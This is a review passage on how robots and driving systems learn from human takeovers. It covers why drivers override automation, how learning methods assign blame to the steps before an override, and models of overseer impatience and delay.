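Interviews can reveal why drivers take over. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla users whether and why they switch off Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a version that also works away from highways. Their answers fall into five groups, and what a learner could infer from the override differs between them.

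| Reason | Examples | What the override shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of failure | The car may misjudge a gap in oncoming traffic | The driver objects to something that may happen next |
| Dislike of current behaviour | Jerky steering, needless lane changes, creeping at junctions | The driver objects to what the car is doing now |
| Doubts about the setting | Bad weather, missing lane markings, unfamiliar roads | The driver doesn't trust the car in this place |
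| Concern for other people | Nervous passengers, confused or angry road users | The objection depends on who is there |
| No objection | A parking manoeuvre at the end of the trip, a short errand, a mountain road that is fun to drive | Nothing about the car's behaviour |

Drivers who take over to avoid a failure don't necessarily think it is likely. One driver, who feared a head-on collision, thought the car would probably have corrected itself but didn't want to risk it. Another, facing a left turn through oncoming traffic, said, "I'm just not willing to find out." If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless takeover, taking over makes sense whenever the probability of a crash is above one in a thousand. Most such overrides will turn out to be unnecessary, even if the driver judges the risk perfectly. A learner should therefore not conclude from a takeover that the driver expected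 a crash.

Drivers can dislike how the car is driving without thinking it is dangerous. One driver believed the car would get through corners safely but took over because it didn't drive the way they would. Simulations like Waymo's, which count only physical contact, would mark this override as unnecessary.

Doubts about the setting are the hardest to connect with particular steps. A driver who switches the system off at the start of a construction zone may have no complaint about how the car drove in the minutes before, in which case RLIF would penalize good driving.

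Concern for others can make an overseer look inconsistent. One driver switched off FSD Beta because a woman was on the corner with her dog. The driver thought the car probably wouldn't hit them but might turn clumsily enough to be embarrassing. On an empty street, the same driver might have let the car make the same turn. A learner that doesn't record who is watching would then have two different responses to the same turn in its data, with nothing to explain the difference.

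Some overrides reflect the driver's condition rather than an objection to the car's driving. Several interviewees turn off FSD Beta when they are tired because they find that supervising it takes close attention. Being in a hurry is a mixed case, since a driver may accept the car's cautious style on most days and object to it only when late for work.

These interviews can't show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited people through online communities, mostly for Tesla owners, and 91% of the participants were men. The answers also mix switching the system off with not switching it on, which isn't an override. And since people described their habits from memory, nobody can match a reason to a particular moment in a drive.

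*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports a survey of people who use partial automation, in which 76% of respondents said they disengage it when they don't trust it, and 68% when driving is fun. These are percentages of people, not overrides, so someone who takes over for fun once a month counts as much as someone who does so every day.

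### Recording the reason with the takeover

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) combined vehicle recordings, which show when drivers took over, with the drivers' own explanations of why. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed while they steered. After each takeover, they handed control back and recorded a voice note about what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they had wanted instead. The researchers then matched the notes to the vehicle data.

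The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or about once every 1.3 km. In the US road safety agency NHTSA's *naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions*, 120 drivers had 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes in 216,585 miles, or one crash or near-crash roughly every 4,900 km. The cars and roads were different, but the gap is so large that few of the Porsche drivers' interventions can have been last-second rescues.

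Schwager and colleagues sort the reasons for taking over into three categories. Some takeovers were necessary because the system could not handle the situation, such as a red light or a junction where the car had to give way. Others corrected wrong information from the map or the sensors. The most common category was personal preference, where the system worked as designed but the driver wanted something else. In one example, the car slowed for a bend more than the driver liked, so the driver pressed the accelerator and handed control back after the bend.

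The study also provides some support for treating a lack of intervention as acceptance. Thirteen of the 17 drivers agreed that they were satisfied with the system in situations where they had not intervened, three were neutral, and one disagreed. However, this was a general impression at the end of the week, and doesn't show that they approved of what the system was doing at every moment they didn't intervene.

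### How many early overrides are objections?

None of these studies gives a share of takeovers that a learner could safely treat as objections. Wang and Zhou started with 16,446 takeovers and kept 6,206, or 38%, after removing turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases. The share of objections could be higher or lower than 38%. The remaining cases may include people who simply wanted to drive. The excluded ones include anticipatory overrides, in which drivers stopped at a red light that the assistance would have ignored. Those drivers surely objected to running the light.

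The takeovers with strong braking in Yang and colleagues' data are a better place to look for early overrides. Of the 145 that could be matched to a map, 71 (49%) came within a minute of an exit or a smaller road. Leaving the highway could explain about half of them, without any objection to the car's driving. Some of these exits will be coincidences, since 40% of the takeovers with little change in speed or steering also came before one. In the other half, drivers may have doubted that the car would slow down properly for the traffic ahead, or preferred to brake themselves.

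The share of early overrides that are objections also depends on the overseer's instructions. Schwager and colleagues asked drivers to use the system as much as possible, hand control back after each takeover and commute without extra stops. These rules leave little room for taking over to drive for fun or change route. Sessions in which people supervise a robot to train it are similar, so a learner can more reasonably treat an override there as an objection. For ordinary users on ordinary trips, the recordings give no basis for assuming that even half of early overrides are objections.

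The driver's next actions can help classify individual takeovers. If the car leaves the highway seconds later, the learner should probably discard the override. If the driver accelerates through a bend and then hands control back, the car was probably too slow. A long stretch of manual driving is ambiguous because the driver may be enjoying the road or may have lost trust in the system. One Tesla owner stopped using the automation for about a month after it braked suddenly on a motorway.

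Asking for a reason is more reliable, but it takes the overseer a lot of work. The Porsche drivers intervened about 20 times on an average drive of 34 minutes. Schwager and colleagues had to exclude 9 of their 26 participants, partly because of the quality of the voice notes.

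## Late overrides: tolerated errors and the search for the offending step

Even when an overseer gives a reason for an override, it may be unclear which steps the learner should change. Suppose the delivery robot in the earlier tree example leaves its path at step 100 and rolls across the grass until the overseer takes over at step 140. A learning method has to select which steps before the override to blame, and the stretch it selects is its blame window.

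### How far back to put the blame

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning in *Learning from Interventions*. They used a short window, marking the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and all earlier steps as good enough. During training, the learner receives a penalty for each step it scores on the wrong side of the threshold between the two labels, and the penalty grows with the score's distance from that threshold.

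The length of the window was based on how far ahead the robot planned, not on the overseer. The robot, a one-tenth-scale racing car, planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres, so it typically reached a bad state about 15 steps after it first planned to go there. Spencer and colleagues argue that this delay is usually much longer than an expert's reaction time. That is plausible for someone watching a car closely over runs of 50 to 70 steps, but less so for someone who has supervised a delivery robot all afternoon.

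In the delivery example, the 15-step window covers steps 125 to 139. The learner marks these as bad but marks the departure from the path and the next 24 steps on the grass as good enough. So a window that is too short teaches the learner that the original mistake was fine. A 60-step window would include the departure, but also 20 steps of good driving before it.

Ignoring the steps before an override doesn't work well either. Spencer and colleagues had a human expert teach the real car a right turn, and compared their method, Expert Intervention Learning, with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the expert does during takeovers. HG-DAgger needed fewer expert samples to stop colliding (223 against 311), but its final policy weaved. Its steering was about 60% jerkier because most of its examples were sharp recoveries. Spencer and colleagues also show that a policy can imitate recoveries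 almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

Fixed windows are still in use. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply one to a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They label the 10 steps before an override as undesirable, and these steps make up a quarter of every training batch. The robot's earlier steps get the same label as an expert's demonstrations, so in the delivery example the departure from the path would count as something to imitate.

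A milder option is to give the suspect steps less weight. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) train a policy to copy recorded actions, but reduce the influence of those in a window just before an override. If the window is too long, the policy loses some good examples but doesn't learn to avoid the actions in them. If it is too short, the policy still copies the departure from the path.

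*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) applies the outcome of a run only to what the robot does after it gets control back, so the earlier departure from the path gets neither credit nor blame. Crediting every step when a run succeeds after a rescue would reward the mistakes that made the rescue necessary, and blaming every step when a run fails despite a rescue would punish the human's corrections.

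### A penalty on the last step

RLIF, the method by Luo and colleagues, penalizes a single step for each override and relies on the value function to carry the penalty back to earlier steps. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, a penalty of −1 at step 139 still counts as about −0.68 at step 100, so distance alone is not a big obstacle. But this holds only if the robot is always overridden after leaving the path. If only one departure in ten leads to an override, the average penalty at step 100 falls to about −0.07.

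Luo and colleagues tested how much timing matters by comparing two artificial overseers. One intervened when its own action would have been clearly better than the robot's, and the other intervened at random moments. Scores are relative to a reference expert, who gets 100.

| Task | Overrides after poor actions | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 |
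| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 |

Random overrides carry no information about mistakes, so the difference between the columns shows what the timing contributed. The difference was large for the pen task and modest for the hopping task. Performance also fell when the artificial overseer was worse at judging which actions were good.

They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The shortfall is at most

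min(loss of the overseer's standard, loss of the overseer's own control) + δε / (1 − γ)

The first part of the guarantee is how much worse than optimal the overseer is, either as a judge or as a driver, whichever is smaller. In the second part, δ is how much worse the robot's action can be than the overseer's before the overseer steps in, ε is how often the learned policy's actions differ from the overseer's, and γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the second part is 100·δ·ε, so a tolerant overseer (large δ) weakens the guarantee considerably. The proof also assumes that the decision to override depends only on the current state and action, so it doesn't account for delayed overrides.

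With a human operator, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. These results show that a person's overrides can be good enough for this method, but Luo and colleagues didn't measure or vary how late the overrides came.

Pronovost and colleagues varied the delay, though only in simulation. Their artificial overseer intervened a fixed number of steps after the robot did something that called for an override. They compared RLIF with their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT).

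| Delay in steps | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The RLIF results for short delays are too uncertain to rank, but the method clearly fails with a 32-step delay. It succeeded in only 62% of runs even without a delay, so lateness can't be its only problem.

### Avoiding overrides without learning the task

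Pronovost and colleagues explain this by asking which policies an overseer would never need to stop. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer steps in when the machine takes action a in state s, the policy's override rate is

Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

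over all states and actions. The possible values of d form a many-sided solid, like a cut gemstone with a great many dimensions. Since the override rate is a weighted sum of these values, the policies with the lowest rate lie together on one part of the surface. This part may be a single corner or a whole flat face.

How many policies avoid overrides depends on what the overseer objects to. If the overseer steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids overrides, but if the overseer steps in only at one bad action in one state, almost all policies do. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the overrides are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies with the lowest override rate. If this difference is small, learning to avoid overrides is enough, because any policy that does so is almost as good as the best of them.

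The delivery robot's overseer may step in only because of trees. A robot that delivers its parcel, one that drives in circles on the lawn and one that never leaves the depot would then all avoid overrides. Even if a delivery is worth 10 points and the other two behaviours are worth nothing, the robot can't learn from the overrides that its task is to deliver the parcel. No general rule for choosing among such policies can help, because whichever policy it picks, another would be better under some possible reward.

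The simulated lander that stayed away from the ground is such a case. Its overseer objects only to fast descents, so RLIF does not reward landing more than staying high up. Among the policies that avoid overrides, RLIF's training favours those with the most varied actions, a criterion unrelated to the task. Separate training runs therefore ended in quite different behaviour.

RIFT adds a preference for staying close to an earlier policy π₀, which the robot has usually learned by copying demonstrations. It maximises

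Σₜ γᵗ · [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

on average. KL measures how much the new policy's choice of actions differs from the old one's, and ω, often just 0.001, sets how much that difference matters. The overrides rule out some behaviour, and the earlier policy guides the choice among what remains. With this addition, the lander learned to land. When Pronovost and colleagues made the overseer so strict that even the expert's normal descent would have led to an override, the lander learned to approach more slowly, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

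The result depends on what the earlier policy has learned. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues used an earlier policy trained only on overrides. It succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

This probably also explains why delay harmed RIFT so little. A late penalty falls on the wrong steps, but the pull towards the earlier policy limits the damage. The 99% success rate therefore suggests that a robot with a good starting policy may not need to find the offending step. It doesn't show that RIFT found that step, so the result is useful to engineers but less so to anyone who wants to know what the overseer objects to.

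Missed overrides were also fairly harmless. When the overseer had a 90% chance of missing the override at each step that called for one, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of runs. False alarms did more damage because each one ended the run, leaving no record of what would have happened next. At the highest rate tested, where 99% of otherwise successful runs would have had a false alarm, the success rate fell to 61%.

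How the software records an override can also matter. If it treats the override as the end of the task, the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. In one experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, who used only artificial overseers, this alone taught the lander to avoid overrides, even though they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore let the learner count the reward it could expect after an override as if the run had continued.

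### Treating the delay as data

Learning from Delayed Interventions, the method by Zhu and colleagues, uses late overrides without blaming a fixed stretch of steps equally. It assumes that the overseer privately assigns a cost c* to each state and action, and takes over at step t when the recent costs add up to more than an intervention threshold α:

Σ c*(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α, summed over i from t − w to t

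The window w is how many steps back the overseer considers errors, such as 30. A distracted overseer has a higher threshold than a focused one, but a single grave error can exceed either threshold at once. This resembles the accumulation models from driving research, except that the total contains no noise and excludes errors older than the window.

Suppose three overseers all assign a cost of 0.1 to each step on the grass, and the window is 30 steps. An overseer with a threshold of 1 takes over at the 11th step on the grass, and one with a threshold of 2.5 at the 26th. The third has a threshold of 3.5. The total cost of the grass levels off at about 3, so this overseer takes over only when something worse happens, such as the robot heading for a tree.

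The learner doesn't know these costs, so it estimates them by comparing stretches of recording. Suppose stretch i ended in an override under threshold αᵢ and stretch j had no override under threshold αⱼ. If αᵢ is at least as high as αⱼ, then

cost of i > αᵢ ≥ αⱼ ≥ cost of j

and the learner can conclude that stretch i was worse. If αᵢ is lower, it can't conclude anything, because a distracted overseer may have let worse errors pass in stretch j than a focused one stopped in stretch i. The learner skips such pairs. It can compare stretches from different runs as well as from the same one.

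The learner then fits a cost function c that makes the known comparisons likely. The probability that stretch i is worse than stretch j is

exp(Σ cᵢ) / [exp(Σ cᵢ) + exp(Σ cⱼ)]

where the sums are the total estimated costs of the two stretches. For totals of 3 and 1, the probability is about 88%.

Comparisons show only which total is higher, and very different cost functions can agree on that. Zhu and colleagues therefore add an expert loss. They take an action a* that the expert chose, add random noise ε, and train the cost function to return the size of the noise:

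(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

The expert's own action should have zero cost, and an action's cost should rise with its distance from the expert's. The full training objective adds this loss to the comparison loss, multiplied by a weight β, and includes a small penalty on extreme parameters. Finally, the learner retrains the robot's policy to copy the expert wherever it has the expert's actions, and to keep the estimated cost low in all recorded states.

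To use this method, the learner needs to know α. Zhu and colleagues get it by asking the expert, after each override or once all the data are in, to choose one of four levels:

| Level | Situation when the expert took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
| 2 | It would have crashed within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot or had missed a clear chance to finish the task |
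| 3 | The run was about to end unless the expert acted at once |
| 4 | The robot had already crashed, or the expert took over too late to save the run |

They chose broad levels because people are often poor at giving exact numbers.

### Severity and origin

The four levels describe how serious the problem had become, not how long ago it began, and seriousness is also what a late override shows best. Under the threshold rule, an override shows that the recent costs added up to more than α, but not how they were spread over the window. With a threshold of 2.5, the cause could be 26 steps with a cost of 0.1 each or a single step with a cost of 2.6. More steps could be to blame when the override comes later.

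If a focused overseer stops the robot soon after it leaves the path, only a few steps can have caused the override, and the learner can assign the cost to leaving the path. It can then recognise the same mistake at the start of a longer stretch that ended near a tree. Zhu and colleagues collect both early and late overrides by giving the expert a target threshold that starts low and rises as the policy improves, because they assume people pay less attention as they come to trust the machine.

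Asking the expert about the delay also changes what the learner can infer from steps without an override. Expert Intervention Learning treats the 25 steps on the grass before the blame window as good enough. But if the expert reports taking over at level 3, those steps show only that the total had not yet reached level 3. The learner can still conclude that the grass is bad if it appears often in stretches that end in a takeover and rarely in those that a focused overseer let pass.

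But the answer still doesn't distinguish a distracted overseer from one who doesn't mind the grass, since both would choose level 3. The threshold combines inattention, patience and tolerance in one number, although only tolerance is part of the objection. To separate them, the learner needs runs in which the same overseer is watching closely and either stops the robot on the grass or lets it continue. If the overseer stepped in because progress had stalled, as the people studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to do, there may be no single offending step.

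### How much it helps to ask about the delay

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human experts supervising simulated cars on a four-lane highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. They don't report how many people took part. The table shows the termination rate, the share of runs that ended because the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
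|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

On the highway, cars trained with the new method also travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger and 130 for Expert Intervention Learning, though they drove slightly more slowly. The advantage was smaller at the roundabout and slight at the intersection, where all three methods completed the task about equally often. The experts had stepped in most on the highway, more than 2,200 times, so the method may need many overrides to work this well.

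Expert Intervention Learning produced the fastest cars on the highway, but every run ended early. Zhu and colleagues explain that it treats driving without an override as good, which makes it too optimistic when overrides come late. They had tried to adapt it to the delays, but marking all 30 steps before an override as bad worked poorly, and so did marking every step outside a 5-step window as good. They settled on marking steps as good only if they came more than 30 steps before an override. HG-DAgger doesn't label any of these steps as good or bad, and it did somewhat better.

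The clearest evidence for asking the expert about the delay comes from a version that used the target threshold instead of the expert's answers. Its termination rate on the highway was 0.58, compared with 0.34 when the learner used the answers. Even with this rough guidance about the delay, the method performed much better than HG-DAgger, but the expert's answers improved it considerably.

The difference between 0.34 and 0.85 reflects other parts of the method as well as the delay labels. The termination rate was 0.99 without the expert loss, and 0.84 with the expert loss but no comparisons. The learner also used extra runs that nobody supervised, in which it automatically labelled every crash as level 4. Without these runs, the rate rose to 0.50.

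The experts' timing wasn't entirely natural either, because they had a target threshold as guidance, though some of their delays were unplanned.

The effect of delay itself is easier to see in a test with a simulated humanoid robot. The robot is too hard for a person to control, so an artificial expert stepped in according to a known cost function. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in average delay.

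| Delay of the overrides | Average reward with HG-DAgger |
|---|---|
| Low | 4165 |
| Average | 3714 |
| High | 3343 |

With the high-delay data, Learning from Delayed Interventions reached a reward of 3863. This recovers a little over 60% of the reward that HG-DAgger lost between low and high delay, although the results varied a lot between evaluations. Earlier interventions would therefore have helped more than correcting for late ones. The method may do less well with real people, because the artificial expert followed the threshold rule that the method assumes.

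### When a takeover makes useful training data

However, stepping in sooner is not always better for training. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when a takeover should begin if the expert can contribute only a limited number of actions. The robot asks for help in this method, so the timing doesn't reveal what the expert objects to, but it does affect what the robot can learn from the expert's actions.

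Suppose a robot can open a drawer but can't grasp the object it has to move next, because the object lies at an unfamiliar angle. If the expert takes over at the beginning, many of their actions demonstrate how to open the drawer, which the robot can already do. If they take over after the grasp has failed, they first have to undo the damage, and the recording may not include the approach the robot needed to learn.

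Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulation by starting the takeover at six fixed points in such a task and training on the same number of expert actions each time. The retrained robot succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert took over immediately and in 78% when the expert took over at step 80.

TimelyDAgger tries to find a good moment for the takeover automatically. The robot asks for help when its internal processing of the scene differs too much from its processing during successful demonstrations. After each takeover, the method compares the expert's first few actions with what the robot had just done and would have done next. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's motion, the takeover was probably too late, and the robot will ask sooner next time. If the expert doesn't reverse the motion and does roughly what the robot would have done, the takeover was probably too early, and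 the robot will wait longer.

Across 15 combinations of tasks and robot models, success averaged 70% with TimelyDAgger, 47% when the expert took over according to a rule triggered by failure, and 49% when the expert demonstrated the whole task. Zhao and colleagues use the failure rule to represent human supervisors, which is unfair to people who foresee trouble, as many people who watched McPherson and colleagues' robots did. All the experts in these simulations were artificial. TimelyDAgger also did best on a real robot that had to plug in a cable, but the reported results come from selected sequences of 30 trials.

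The comparison with the expert's first actions could also help with ordinary overrides, because it takes no extra work from the overseer. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the delay automatically in future work. A sharp reversal at the start of a takeover would be one sign of a late override, but it wouldn't show how late the override was. An overseer would turn the delivery robot back towards the path whether it had just rolled onto the grass or had been crossing the lawn for 40 steps.

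## Overrides that respond to stalled progress

Some late overrides respond to a lack of progress rather than to a particular wrong step. For example, a robot arm might hover above a socket for half a minute without lowering the plug. It damages nothing and breaks no rule, but the person watching takes over because the plug isn't going in.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that many overrides respond to stalled progress. In their study, eight people experienced in steering robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it was still learning three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

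### Bad actions and slow progress

To score the recordings, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task, along with its value functions Q* and V*. They then made two comparisons. One used the ratio

Q*(s, robot's action) / Q*(s, best action)

which is 1 when the robot does the best possible thing and lower when it does something worse. If people react to bad actions, the ratio should be clearly lower where they took over. It was nearly the same as elsewhere.

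The other comparison used progress over the last k steps:

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and every task. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule for when a person steps in:

P(override) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the least progress the overseer tolerates, α is the probability of an override when progress is below δ, and β is the probability when progress is at least δ.

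### A robot that hovers

Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 point and each step of delay reduces that value by 1%, so the value with n steps left is 0.99ⁿ. The robot moves efficiently until it is 50 steps from the end, where the value is about 0.605, and then hovers there safely. The example uses k = 9 and three invented values, δ = 0.02, α = 30% and β = 2%.

If the robot had kept moving for nine steps, its value would have risen by 0.057 to 0.662, so the chance of an override would have stayed at 2%. When it hovers, steps without progress gradually fill the nine-step window. Progress over the window is still 0.024 after five hovering steps, but after six it is 0.018, and the chance of an override jumps to 30%. A momentary-state model has to assign the fifth and sixth steps the same chance, because the robot is in the same place doing the same thing.

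The example also shows that the ratio barely changes for small mistakes. Hovering for one step delays the task by one step, so its ratio is 0.99. Moving a step backwards has a ratio of 0.98. Only an action that takes a long time to undo, such as dropping the object, has a much lower ratio. Even people who reacted to every small mistake would therefore produce nearly the same ratios, so the first comparison is weaker evidence against the momentary-state model than it seems.

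The second comparison doesn't settle the question either, because an overseer can see a dropped can in the current camera image without remembering the last nine steps. A cleaner test would compare moments when the robot is in the same state but got there differently. However, Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about history from people's physical corrections of a robot.

### How well the rule predicts people

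Teegavarapu and colleagues searched for the k and δ that best predicted the overrides, using one setting for all tasks and participants. They compared the resulting rule with one based on the quality of the robot's action, and with random guesses made as often as people stepped in. Precision is the share of predicted overrides that happened, and recall is the share of actual overrides that the rule predicted.

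| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress predicts overrides better than the quality of the action does, but about five in six of its predictions are false alarms. Its scores may also be too high, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the data they tuned the rule on and the data they tested it on as held-out, and don't say whether they kept the two separate.

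The best fit used a window of 9 steps and a threshold of −0.158. A hovering robot makes exactly zero progress, which is above that threshold, so the fitted rule groups it with a robot that is doing well. On the example's scale, the value would have to fall from 0.605 to below 0.447 within nine steps to cross the threshold. That is a loss of about 30 steps' worth of work, which might happen if the robot dropped the can.

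So the fitted rule mostly detects setbacks. Plateaus may still matter to people. A robot that has barely begun to learn stalls much of the time, so a plateau does little to predict the exact step at which someone will lose patience. But this study has less direct evidence for plateaus than the headline finding suggests. Setbacks could also explain the lower level of progress before takeovers, so the direct evidence consists largely of a few plotted runs in which takeovers followed a flat or falling value.

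The fitted probabilities, 59.9% for α and 37.7% for β, are also far too high to apply at every step. At 37.7% per step, about nine in ten stretches of five good steps would contain an override. The random guesses imply that people stepped in at only about 8% of the steps tested. Anyone reusing the rule should keep its form but refit the probabilities.

### Ranking learning methods

A simulated overseer is useful to engineers if it identifies the methods that work with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore had four participants supervise six learning methods on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in all. They ranked the methods by final success rate, then did the same with simulated overseers. The overseer that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking as the real people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other simulated overseers' rankings matched the human one less closely.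 The one that reacted to poor actions, for example, favoured HG-DAgger.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the test is still coarse. Two of the six methods are versions of Q-OIL itself, and two others, including RLIF, failed to learn within the time allowed, so there is little evidence for the order of those two at the bottom. A ranking can also be correct even when the simulated overseer steps in at the wrong moments, which the false alarms suggest it often does.

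### What the participants had been asked to do

The participants followed the procedure of HIL-SERL, a widely used system for training robots under human supervision. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the system, gives two main reasons to step in: the robot is heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state, or it is stuck and would need a long time to recover without help. Teegavarapu and colleagues likewise report that participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. Participants may therefore have responded to stalls partly because they were following the procedure.

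HIL-SERL also tells operators to step in often at the beginning, to show the robot solutions from many different positions. The timing of these overrides depends more on the teaching plan than on anything the robot has just done.

The simulated tasks also involved no danger, so the participants had few reasons to step in except failure and delay. The study can show that stalls lead to overrides, but not what share of overrides stalls would cause where a machine could also hurt someone.

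Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list the situations in which HIL-SERL needs a person. The arm may oscillate around one spot, move steadily away from its target, run into obstacles or get stuck against the object it is handling. Only running into obstacles clearly involves danger. The list comes from their own observations and doesn't include how often each situation occurs.

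Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, go further and call attempts that are safe but unproductive the main cost to human supervisors. They built an automatic overseer that adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε per step:

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) · Σᵢ γʳⁱ · [ε − (Vₜ₋ᵢ − Vₜ₋ᵢ₋₁)]

The sum covers the last K steps, and γʳ gives older steps less weight. Without that discount, the sum equals K·ε minus the progress over the window, which is close to the rule in Q-OIL. Unlike that rule, this one uses a positive ε, so a hovering robot builds up a shortfall at every step. Deng and colleagues avoid a trigger based on low value alone because a robot often passes through low-value moments when it makes contact, lines up a part or adjusts its grip.

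On five tasks with a real arm, people controlled the robot for 34.3% of the steps under ordinary HIL-SERL, 24.6% with an alternative that reacted to predicted failures, and 14.6% when the automatic overseer helped. This suggests that stalls, including those without a setback, caused a good part of the human work. The figures don't measure exactly how much, because the automatic overseer also steers the robot back to a promising position, and a robot that learns faster needs less help of every kind.

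### Impatience and prohibition

An overseer enforcing a prohibition intervenes when the robot is in the forbidden set or heading for it. An impatient overseer intervenes even though the robot's state and actions are allowed, because the likely benefit of waiting longer doesn't justify the delay.

Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, provide a model of pure impatience, and Teegavarapu and colleagues cite it in support of their own. It describes a parent who watches a child struggle with a task. Every failed attempt costs the parent c in time or frustration and lowers p, the parent's estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Success by the child is worth more than a takeover, because the child learns something. Since p only falls while the child keeps failing, the best policy is to wait as long as

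p · (value of the child's success − value of taking over) ≥ c

and to take over after that. Suppose the difference in value is 1, and p is 1/2 at the start and 1/(n + 2) after n failures. With c at 0.1, the parent takes over after nine failures. A parent in a hurry, with c at 0.2, takes over after four. The child does the same things in both cases, and neither parent forbids any of them.

Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behavior of 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on hockey clothes. Parents took over more steps when the steps were harder and when they thought the child was less capable. They took over fewer after reading that dressing teaches children useful skills. The study recorded which steps parents took over, but not how long they waited before doing so. Parents also rated the child's ability only afterwards, when having just helped a lot might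 have lowered their ratings. The results therefore support the factors in the model better than its account of timing.

One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited 10 to 20 seconds before intervening when a robot got stuck against a wall, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

Drivers get impatient too, like the Porsche driver who pressed the accelerator in a bend. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that individual drivers intervened consistently at particular places, such as a few bends on their commute, but not at every similar place. The car should therefore change its speed only in those bends.

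An overseer may override out of impatience and to enforce a prohibition at the same time. A car that stops on a motorway is making no progress, and it also isn't allowed to stop there. A flat value before an override is therefore a reason to suspect impatience, but it doesn't rule out a prohibition.

Other runs can help the learner tell whether the overseer objects to the robot's position or to its staying there. If the overseer has watched the robot pass through the same position forty times on its way to success and never objected, the position is almost certainly allowed, and the objection must be to staying there. The learner could also vary how much the overseer loses by waiting. An overseer with nothing else to do should give a stalled robot more time, but should stop it just as early when it reaches for something forbidden.

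The first movements of the takeover are a weaker clue because people steer imperfectly. An impatient overseer should carry on towards the goal, while one who objects to the robot's position should back away from that position. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, however, 30.1% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from the goal than before, and 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have.

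### What a learner should do after a plateau

A learner that adds the robot's last state to the forbidden set after every override will forbid states the robot needs if the overseer is impatient. Robots tend to stall at the hardest part of a task, which is often right next to the goal. If the robot stalls with a plug a centimetre above the socket, the learner forbids a position that every successful attempt must pass through. Each further stall adds more of the space around the socket, until the robot can no longer do the task.

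A penalty on the last step before the override, as in RLIF, has a similar but milder effect. RLIF failed with the real users in the ranking test, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because HIL-SERL has no such penalty and also failed.

There is also evidence that a small penalty can help. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) subtract λρⁱ from the reward of the step i places before an override, where ρ is less than 1, so the penalty is smaller for earlier steps. They found that the penalty made training on a real robot arm substantially more efficient. Their operators stepped in when the robot was likely to fail, cause damage or stray too far to recover, so a larger share of these overrides probably followed something bad.

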